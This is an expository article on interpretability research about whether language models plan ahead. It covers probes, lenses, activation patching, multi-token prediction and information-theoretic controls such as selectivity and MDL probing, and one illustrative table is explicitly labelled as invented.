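# Probing language models for future tokens and final answers: what a probe can and cannot show about planning

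## Hidden states, probes and what "planning" could mean

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model's basic training consists of predicting the next one. Yet models finish rhymes and reach conclusions many sentences later, so researchers ask whether a model's internal activity already contains information about words it has not yet written. A common way to check is to train a probe, a small model that takes the language model's internal activity as input and predicts a chosen target, such as a later word, a final answer or the length of a response. Training the probe does not change the language model. It is easy to conclude too much from a probe's success, and much of the disagreement about whether language models plan is about what that success means.

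### How a transformer writes

The language models in these studies are transformers. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes how one open model, GPT-J-6B, processes text. GPT-J turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, then passes the vector through 28 layers, each of which modifies it. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. A 500-token prompt therefore produces 500 × 28 = 14,000 hidden states, and a probe usually reads just one.

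Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Through attention, a position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at the end of a prompt can therefore carry information from the whole prompt, and later positions can draw on it. This makes planning mechanically possible. For example, a model could work out a rhyme word at the end of one line and retrieve it while writing the next.

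To choose a token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position and passes it to the output layer, which computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,400 in GPT-J). The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the new token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

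Under greedy decoding, a prompt determines the entire continuation, so a probe for a future word has a single correct answer. Sampling can produce different words from the same prompt, and no probe can predict which one will be drawn. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses greedy completions to train its probes and 20 random samples per pair of prompts to measure how often an intervention changes the result.

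### Probes and lenses

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed the linear probe on image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing what they measure. Their formula is still the standard one:

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row of weights per label, and b holds one constant per label. Each row yields a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and the softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label.

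To probe for a future word, researchers run the language model on many texts, store the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and let the model continue each text. They then train the probe to predict the future word the model wrote from the stored hidden state, using most of the examples for training and the rest for testing. Ma and Rui, for example, used the openings of 1,200 rhyming couplets, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

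Some probes have many weights, and some are nonlinear. A linear probe from GPT-J's hidden state to its full vocabulary has 4,096 × 50,400 weights, more than 200 million. A low-rank probe uses fewer weights by first mapping the hidden state to a narrow layer of r units, and it is still linear unless it includes a nonlinear step. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a low-rank probe with r = 256 and a nonlinear step. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses small neural networks with one hidden layer.

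A probe's score measures how well the probe can read information from a layer, not how much information the network has added, since layers only transform their input. Alain and Bengio make this point with ResNet-50, an image classifier. Their probes misclassified 94% of images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, because the later layers had put the same information into a form that a weighted sum could read. In a language model under greedy decoding, the prompt and the model's weights already determine every later word, so a sufficiently powerful predictor could in principle work out the whole continuation from the prompt. A probe is informative because it is too weak to work out the continuation by itself.

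Two forerunners of future-token probes decode a model's next-token prediction from its hidden states. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, feeds a hidden state from a middle layer straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a provisional prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found this method brittle because layers can represent the same thing in different ways. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Their tuned lens first applies a learned correction for each layer, replacing h with Ah + b, and trains A and b to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Both lenses show how the prediction for one position develops from layer to layer. Predicting tokens at later positions requires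 a different training target, which Pal and colleagues used.

Four measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the probe's top prediction is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share in which the correct token is among the probe's five most probable predictions. For yes-or-no targets, AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For numerical targets such as response length, mean absolute error is the average distance between the prediction and the true value, in the target's units.

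### Four claims about one rhyme

Ma and Rui give a model the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and ask for a second line that rhymes. A suitable answer is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Four things might be true of the word "night" just after the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.

The future word might be predictable from the text alone. English has a limited number of rhymes for "fright", and fear fits with darkness, so a reader who never looked inside the model would rank "night" high among their guesses. Input features that make the target predictable in this way are called surface cues. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the clearer example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

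The word might also be decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden state at the line break better than suitable baselines can, such as a predictor that sees only the text. Even then, the model may never use the information that the probe reads. As Ma and Rui note, the model may simply attend to "fright" at the line break and store information about its sound that no later computation uses.

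A stronger claim is that the model causally uses the information, meaning that changing the decoded information in the hidden state changes the later output in the predicted way. Activation patching replaces the hidden state at the line break with the one from another run, such as a run whose first line ended in "pain". Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state during generation. If the second line now ends in "rain", the hidden state at the line break helped determine the rhyme. Ma and Rui found that large models can fail this test even when the rhyme is clearly decodable.

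The strongest claim is that the model computed "night" in order to write it later, and that this computation shaped the words leading up to it. The words "Hoped that dawn would end the" lead into "night" much better than into "bite". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such shaping from the model Gemma2 9B. Without steering, the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so steering changed words well before the last one.

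An example from Hanna and Ameisen separates planning from causal use alone. If a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", and deleting this representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, then the model has used the information. But it would have written "is" next in any case, so the representation did not affect the words leading up to "Austin". In contrast, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" rather than "a" before it can write "accountant", so the later word determines the earlier one.

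The most ambitious claim has two parts, and one can be true without the other. Steering can show that a representation shapes the words in between, but it cannot show why training produced that representation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching, computing features now that help only later tokens, from breadcrumbs, features that help the current token and happen to help later ones too. A claim also does not always require the one before it. A model may use information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so a failed probe does not rule out causal use.

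### Who calls what "planning"

Researchers mean different things by "planning". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) has one of the most demanding definitions, which contrasts planning with improvisation, where the model chooses each token only when it is about to produce it.

| Authors | Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | do not call it planning | Later tokens are decodable from one hidden state |
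| Dong and colleagues | response planning | A probe on the prompt's hidden states predicts a property of the whole response |
| Xu and colleagues | latent planning | Later tokens, the answer or the reasoning length are decodable during written reasoning |
| Ma and Rui | latent planning | A representation of future output causally shapes generation |
| Wu and colleagues | planning for the future | The model computes features for the benefit of later tokens |
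| Hanna and Ameisen | latent planning | A representation causes the later word and also a context that fits it |
| Maar and colleagues | successful planning | The same, and the words in between make the goal more likely |
| Nainani and colleagues | planning | Suppressing a feature for the later word removes that word and changes the next token and at least one in between |

Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku also belongs near the bottom of the table, because they looked for words that the model had selected before starting a line and that influenced how it wrote the line. Researchers can use the same term for different things. Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" to mean creating a representation that encodes a later token, whereas Hanna and Ameisen use it only when that representation also causes the token.

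Whether the same experiment shows planning depends on the definition. Dong and colleagues asked models to continue a story with an animal character and trained probes to predict the animal from the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this, and on Llama-3 8B their probes reached F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false ones) of 0.6 to 0.7 with four possible animals. They then replaced the hidden states at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change at all. The models had planned the animal by Dong and colleagues' definition, but probably not by Hanna and Ameisen's. However, the patching changed only one position, so the model could still attend to the rest of the prompt. The result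 is therefore evidence that the model does not settle on an animal at the last token, but weaker evidence that it makes no early choice at all.

### The planning horizon

A planning horizon is how far ahead a model's hidden states carry specific information about what it will write, as measured by a stated method. For single tokens, the natural unit is look-ahead distance, the number of tokens between the probed position and the predicted token. Other targets need other units, such as the number of reasoning steps left before the answer.

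In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing dataset. A horizon derived from that performance therefore depends on all four, as well as on the prediction target.

Probe results can depend on the dataset, the target and the type of probe. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's linear probes predicted tokens eight positions ahead no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, but on couplets the same kind of probe could predict a rhyme word about eight tokens ahead. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes for the next tokens, the final answer and the total length of the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Results for these targets can differ, because a model might represent roughly how long its reasoning will be without representing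 the answer it will reach. A nonlinear probe can also find information that a linear probe misses, and so give a longer horizon for the same hidden states.

Nainani and colleagues object to studies that fix the distance in advance. In their tests on programming problems, Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvisation across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next. An average over many positions at one fixed distance could miss a plan that appears only where the code requires one.

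## Reading the next few tokens from a single hidden state

Pal and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to decode tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state, so they devised several methods and compared them. They took one vector from GPT-J-6B, at one layer and one token position, and used it to predict the next four tokens. They labeled these tokens N = 0 to N = 3, so N = 0 is the next token, at look-ahead distance one, and N = 3 is at distance four.

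### Two linear maps and two transplants

The simplest method is a linear map from the hidden state to a logit for each token in GPT-J's vocabulary. A variant, which extends the tuned lens, is trained to predict the last layer's hidden state at a later position. GPT-J's output layer then turns the predicted vector into a token. Pal and colleagues trained a separate map of each kind for each layer and each of the four distances.

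The transplant methods use GPT-J itself as the decoder. Pal and colleagues ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and at one layer replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with the state from the original text. The remaining layers then processed the transplanted state. If the model writes what it would have written after the original text, the state must have carried the necessary information. They tried four fixed prompts. A failure might only mean that the prompt was bad, so they also learned a prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors that take the place of word embeddings. Training changed only these vectors, not GPT-J, to bring the model's predictions after the transplant as close as possible to its original ones.

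The texts came from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection used to train GPT-J. The linear maps were trained on 100,000 token positions, with an average of 518 tokens of preceding text, and the learned prompts were trained on 10,000 of those positions. The test set had another 1,000 positions. A prediction counted as correct if it matched GPT-J's own top choice. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy at its best layer.

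| Method | Input | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary | One hidden state | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to future state | One hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Fixed prompt | Hidden state and the true tokens in between | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Learned prompt | Hidden state and the true tokens in between | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

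These numbers need a baseline. A unigram model ignores context and ranks tokens by their overall frequency. A bigram model uses one token of context, and estimates the probability of token v after token u from counts of adjacent pairs:

p(v | u) = count(u, v) / count(u)

Pal and colleagues built a bigram model from 900,000 Pile documents, and it correctly predicted the token at distance two in 20.1% of test cases. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so both linear maps clearly beat the bigram model, but the fixed prompt does not. The linear maps' accuracies of 15% to 19% at distances three and four are hard to interpret because there is no bigram figure for those distances.

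The learned prompt's accuracy at distance two was highest around layer 14, the middle of the network, whereas its accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. Pal and colleagues took this as a sign that the middle layers encode later tokens. But the method produces part of this pattern. A later position can draw on a transplanted state only through attention in the layers above it, so a transplant after the last layer cannot affect later tokens. The decline in the upper layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers no longer encode later tokens.

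Accuracy also rose sharply with the probability GPT-J gave its next token. When that probability was below 30%, the learned prompt correctly predicted the token after it in 26% of cases, compared with 57% for probabilities of 30% to 60%, 77% for 60% to 90%, and 95% above that. Pal and colleagues also checked whether multi-token names explained the results and found that they did not. Accuracy on named entities was 44%, 42% and 37% at distances two, three and four, similar to or slightly lower than the overall figures.

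### Easy positions and supplied words

Pal and colleagues trained and tested only at positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the text. They did this to simplify the analysis, but it removed many positions where several continuations were plausible. Models tend to be right when they are confident, and the method works best when the model is confident, so the filter probably raises every figure in the table. Measuring the size of this effect would require results for unfiltered positions.

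A more serious problem affects the transplants. To test distance two, the researchers put the true next token into the prompt, just after the transplanted state. To test distance four, they put in three true tokens. With c for the tokens of the new prompt and x for those of the original text, the model's input is

c_1, …, c_M, x_{T+1}, …, x_{T+N}

and the only other trace of the original text is the transplanted state at c_M. The learned prompts had the same help during training. GPT-J therefore reads the words in between as ordinary text, and has to predict only the one that follows them.

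In the table, the linear maps use only the hidden state, and their accuracy falls with distance. The fixed prompt's accuracy rises from 20.8% to 36.5% because each further step adds another true word to the input. A hidden state probably doesn't contain more information about the fourth token than about the second.

The accuracy of predicting a later token from one hidden state is 29.2% at distance two. The figure of "more than 48%" in the abstract of *Future Lens* does not measure this accuracy. To measure what the transplanted state contributes, one could keep the prompt and the supplied words but transplant a state from an unrelated text. Pal and colleagues do not report such a control.

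### Why "York" is easy

Pal and colleagues illustrate their methods with the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". If a linear map can predict "York" from the hidden state at "in", before the model has written "New", it may seem that the model already has the whole name in mind. But "York" would be a good guess even if the state held no information about it beyond the next token. The probability of a token w at distance two is a sum over all possible next tokens v:

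p(w at distance 2) = Σ_v p(v at distance 1) × p(w | v)

Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 as the next token, and "York" follows "New" in 60% of cases. Then the probability that "York" is the token after next is at least 0.54. A linear map can learn to predict "York" in that position whenever the hidden state indicates that "New" is next, without any information about Madison Square Garden.

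The transplant makes the task even easier. GPT-J receives "New" and predicts the next token, then receives "New York" and predicts the one after that. It would often predict "York" and "City" whatever the prompt was about.

A better test would compare prompts that share the next word but differ in the word after it. For example, "The Superdome is located in" should continue with "New Orleans". A probe that predicted "Orleans" here and "York" for Madison Square Garden would be using information that a table of word pairs does not contain. The bigram baseline is a crude version of this test, and the linear map's nine-point lead suggests that hidden states carry some of this information. However, each GPT-J hidden state was based on about 500 tokens of text and each bigram prediction on only one, so information about the topic alone might explain the lead.

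Pal and colleagues' visualisation tool, built from the learned prompts, has the same ambiguity. For example, the hidden state at the end of "Marty McFly from" yields "Back to the Future" at layer 25. Getting a film title from a single vector is striking, but the title is a fixed phrase, and its first word or two are enough to predict the rest.

### How far ahead on ordinary text?

Ma and Rui later tested linear probes on general text without supplying any words in between. They had three large models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, greedily continue 1,200 sequences from the Pile. They trained a probe on these completions for each layer and a range of distances, and compared it with a unigram model built from the same completions. Top-5 accuracy fell steadily with distance until, at eight tokens, it was no better than the unigram model's at any layer in any model. Top-1 accuracy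 followed the same pattern.

Ma and Rui had about 21,000 test predictions per probe and estimated a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The true margin is wider because the predictions come from only 200 sequences, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Even so, the results followed the same pattern in three models from different developers.

A unigram baseline is useful for finding where a probe's signal ends, but much less useful for explaining the signal at shorter distances. A probe can beat it at distance three using only rough information about the topic, or about which words tend to occur near the current one. Bigram or longer word-sequence baselines at each distance would show how much of the curve comes from ordinary word statistics, but Ma and Rui did not include them.

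The result also doesn't prove that hidden states contain nothing about the eighth token. If the training sequences were as long as the test sequences, each probe was trained on roughly 100,000 positions. The models' vocabularies range from about 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so most tokens would appear rarely or never in the training data. A probe with more data, or one with a coarser target such as the topic of the next sentence, might detect information about text further ahead.

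### The word after "a" or "an"

Articles make a better test than "New York". Thousands of words can follow "a", so knowing common word pairs helps little in predicting the next word, and the article has to fit the word after it, as in "an accountant". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) applied the linear map to a future state from *Future Lens* to the hidden state just before an article, targeting the word just after the article, two tokens ahead. For each of three models with one to three billion parameters, they trained the map on 90,000 examples from Wikipedia and tested it on 10,000.

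At the best layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions in about 90% of cases. Kim and Lee also trained maps at random positions in the same kind of text, and these did much worse. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 81.8% for articles and 45.1% for random positions. A French and an Italian model showed similar gaps. All these maps were most accurate in late layers, unlike the transplants into GPT-J.

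Kim and Lee filtered their examples even more strictly than Pal and colleagues, keeping only those where both the article and the word after it were the model's top choice. This raises the accuracies, but it cannot explain the gap, because the random positions passed the same filter. The gap may instead arise because an article rarely changes what can follow, while the word in between at a random position often does. Predicting the word after an article is therefore close to predicting the next content word.

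The study also tested whether the models use this information. Kim and Lee found a direction in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent a model's input tokens) that separates words starting with vowel sounds from those starting with consonant sounds. They ran the linear map in reverse to find the matching direction in the hidden state before the article. They then set the state's component along that direction to its average value for the other article. At the best layers, this flipped the choice between "a" and "an" in roughly 84% to 90% of cases in the small models, and in 86% in the 70B model.

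Kim and Lee conclude that the models predict the coming word and choose "a" or "an" to fit it. This is plausible, and if correct, it is a small example of a later word influencing an earlier one. But the effect appeared only in the final layers, at layer 78 of 80 in the large model, where the hidden state also contains the choice of article. The average value for "an" comes from states that are about to produce "an", so inserting it may push the model towards that article directly, without changing any prediction of the noun.

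### Getting several tokens out of a frozen model

Each run of a large model takes a lot of compute, so engineers try to save time by getting several tokens from one run. Multi-token prediction usually adds output heads to the model, one for each distance ahead. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (2025) likens linear heads to linear probes. The comparison is exact only if the model stays frozen, since otherwise training the heads also changes the hidden states.

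Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, asked how well ordinary models can predict the second token without extra prediction heads. To compute the sum from the "York" example with the model's own probabilities, they ran the model once and kept the most likely next tokens until these covered 99% of the probability. They then ran the model again with each of these tokens appended and averaged the resulting predictions, weighting each by the probability of its next token. This worked better for larger models, whose next-token predictions are more concentrated, and the results varied strongly with the kind of text. The procedure doesn't require the original hidden state to contain the second token, so a model with no foresight could do well.

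Mehra and colleagues then trained heads to predict the second token on frozen Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using German-to-English translation. Each head was a full transformer layer that could attend to every earlier position, but top-5 accuracy was only 50% to 61%, depending on model size. Summing over next tokens gave 68% to 78%, although those models had the advantage of fine-tuning on the translation task. When the rest of the model was trained along with the heads, accuracy improved but still fell short of summing. They think this is because the hidden layers specialise in the next token. This suggests that much of what a model can predict about the second token becomes available only after it has run on a candidate for the first.

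Other researchers append placeholder tokens to the prompt and read the model's predictions at those positions. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, gave a pretrained model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by placeholders. Each token of the correct answer, "two plus two equals four", was among the model's top 200 predictions at the right position. After the model was fine-tuned with special mask tokens, each was in the top ten.

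*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. Its placeholder is the average of the prompt's token embeddings, and the model checks each proposed token against its ordinary prediction before accepting it. With one placeholder and 29 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B produced an average of 1.73 tokens per run. One of these is always the ordinary next token, so the correct extra token was among the candidates in about 73% of runs. The average fell to 1.71 with two placeholders and 1.57 with three, but the fixed computing budget also left fewer candidates for each placeholder.

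A placeholder passes through every layer and can attend to the whole prompt, so the model does new computation for the later token. The method therefore doesn't read a stored state, despite the word "probing" in the paper's title. The results show what a frozen model can compute with an extra position, which may be more than it had represented at the last word of the prompt.

Training can also increase the amount of information about later tokens in the hidden states. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, some on the next token alone and others on several future tokens or their hidden states. They then trained linear probes on the frozen models' last layer. Multi-token training generally made later tokens easier to decode but worsened next-token prediction. One modification improved the probes' accuracy on later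 tokens while making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Training only on the next token thus encourages decodable information about later tokens mainly where it helps predict the next one.

Probes can still read some later tokens in such models, largely because those tokens are predictable from the nearby text. Predicting the next token well often requires recognising the phrase it belongs to, and that phrase also suggests the token after it. A probe's success two or three tokens ahead is therefore weak evidence of planning. Success on a later token that can't be guessed from the phrase or the topic would be stronger evidence.

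## Has the probe learned the task itself? Controls for probe capacity

Even when no word statistic explains a probe's success, a probe with enough weights and training examples may have learned to work out the later word itself from whatever the hidden state preserves of the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network's representations.

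### The prompt already contains the answer

Their argument rests on mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, its uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows X. A fair choice between two rhyme words has an entropy of one bit. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on X can add information about Y. For any function c,

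I(Y; c(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

A hidden state h is a function of the prompt X, so it can't contain more information about Y than the prompt does. It need not contain less, either. Two different texts almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle some function g recovers the text from them, and

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; g(h)) = I(Y; X)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. Pimentel and colleagues gave this proof for BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences at once, but it holds for any network that gives different inputs different representations.

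Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines every later word, so H(Y | X) is zero. If the hidden state at the end of the prompt differs for every prompt, it therefore contains complete information about every later word. A GPT-J hidden state is large enough for this, since it holds 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number and a 500-token prompt needs at most about 7,800. A network with random weights would also give each prompt a different hidden state. Its states would therefore contain the same information about what the trained model goes on to write, so mutual information cannot distinguish the two networks.

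Pimentel and colleagues also drew a practical conclusion. A probe's cross-entropy H_q(Y | h) gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | h)

Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best-performing probe, whatever its size, because a better probe gives a tighter bound on the information in the hidden state. This advice becomes absurd for future words, because the best probe would reconstruct the prompt from the hidden state, run a copy of the language model on it and score 100% however far ahead the word is. They acknowledged that probe results can also be read as showing that the network makes information easier to extract, and they called for a rigorous definition of "easier".

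### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. They consider an army that intercepts encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't. The definition therefore includes the reader, as a set V of allowed predictors:

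H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true Y given X, and "inf" is the lowest average that any predictor in V can reach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. I_V is ordinary mutual information if V contains every function, and it measures the information about Y that a linear probe can extract from X if V contains only linear probes.

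When V is limited, the data-processing inequality no longer holds for usable information. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information but a lot of usable information, and a transformer's layers can likewise make information about a future word more usable. A probing result therefore has to specify V, because it measures how much that limited family of probes can extract from the hidden state.

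Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, adapted this idea to measure what a hidden state adds to a baseline B. They train one probe on the baseline and the state together and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the state, then subtract:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

This would suit the "New York" problem. If B identifies the next token, both probes have the information that "New" comes next, so the difference in their performance measures how much the hidden state helps to choose between "York" and "Orleans". Comparing a probe on h with a separate probe on B gives a different result, because the probe on h does worse when h lacks information that B has. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) distrust probe losses as a measure of information and estimate mutual information without a probe.

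### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe memorises, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on arbitrary labels. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred, regardless of context. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so memorising the tags improves test accuracy.

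Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

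All four probes have similar accuracy on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe also learned random tags almost perfectly, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe memorised many of the random tags too, so it also needs a control. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

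Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity because it favours probes that are bad at memorising. They point out that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, and they see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the paper, although another test there had suggested the opposite.

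Control accuracy depends on the hidden state as well as the probe. A random tag is a function of the word, so a state that makes the word easy to identify also makes the control task easy. Hewitt and Liang found this in ELMo. The same linear probe scored slightly lower on parts of speech at the second layer than at the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0), probably because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. When selectivity is low, one can't tell what the probe exploited, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the probe achieved its score on the real task by memorising.

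### A control task for future words

A control task for a future-token probe should assign random labels to the information the probe could use to memorise answers. On ordinary text, that is mainly the next token, since a probe can learn that "York" follows "New". The control would pair each possible next token with one random token, drawn according to how often tokens occur at the distance being tested. For example, the probe might have to predict "seven" wherever the model is about to write "New". High accuracy would show that the probe can memorise a large table of word pairs.

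For rhymes, the obvious thing to memorise from is the last word of the first line. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing, and the first lines all end in one of 100 words. The real target is the word the model writes at the end of the second line. For the control, the researcher pairs each of the 100 words with a random word from the list of second-line endings, so every line ending in "fright" gets "shore" and every line ending in "pain" gets "bell". With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

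| Probe | Real rhyme | Random pairing | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64% | 20% | 64 − 20 = 44 |
| One large hidden layer | 68% | 63% | 68 − 63 = 5 |

The large probe scores four points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could have reached nearly all of its score by memorising word pairs. The linear probe memorised only a fifth of the random pairs from the same data, so its 64% is better evidence that the states encode the rhyme in a simple, shared form.

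A stricter version trains the probe on 80 of the first-line words and tests it on the other 20. Memorised pairs no longer help, so control accuracy should fall to chance. The probe can still succeed on the real task if the states represent "night" similarly after "fright" and after "light". Neither version shows that the model has chosen a word, because a probe could pass both by detecting the sound of "fright" and predicting a common rhyme.

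### Shuffled labels and untrained models

Many studies use a simpler control, shuffling the real labels among the examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports results from this control for networks trained on small formal tasks. For parity (whether a count is odd or even), probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

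This test is good at catching leaks, such as training examples that reappear in the test set with their labels, but poor at measuring capacity. If every label is random, memorising the training set doesn't help on new examples, so even an enormous probe scores at chance. Hewitt and Liang's control does test capacity, because it gives each word a fixed random tag and the same words recur in the test set. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) ran shuffled-label controls on response length in *How Much is Left?*, and these are also poor at measuring capacity.

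Shuffling labels within groups makes the test more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 on a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 on a Qwen model with 7 billion. They therefore used information besides position. The same design would help with future-token probes on poems or code, where line position alone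 makes some tokens likely.

Another baseline keeps the probe and labels but replaces the language model with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on its output labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The nonlinear probe did slightly better on the random network than on that layer. Random layers mix in information about neighbouring words without destroying any information, and a probe can use the result to label words accurately.

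For future words, the researcher would feed the same prompts to an untrained transformer and train the probe to predict what the trained model wrote. Any accuracy this probe reaches must come from the text and the probe itself. If a probe does much better on the trained model, then training made the future words easier to read, but not necessarily by creating a plan, because training also produces features for topic and grammar that help to predict later words. A small gap is just as ambiguous, because untrained networks preserve word identity particularly well. Hewitt and Liang's probes had a selectivity of only 20.6 on the random network, so the similar accuracies probably had different causes.

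### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to achieve a probe's accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label takes only −log₂ p bits to send if the probe gives it probability p. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total also includes its complexity.

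In the version that is easiest to run, the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

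where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A regularity that the probe can learn from few examples soon makes the labels cheap. Arbitrary pairings stay expensive, because the probe has to see each one before it can predict it.

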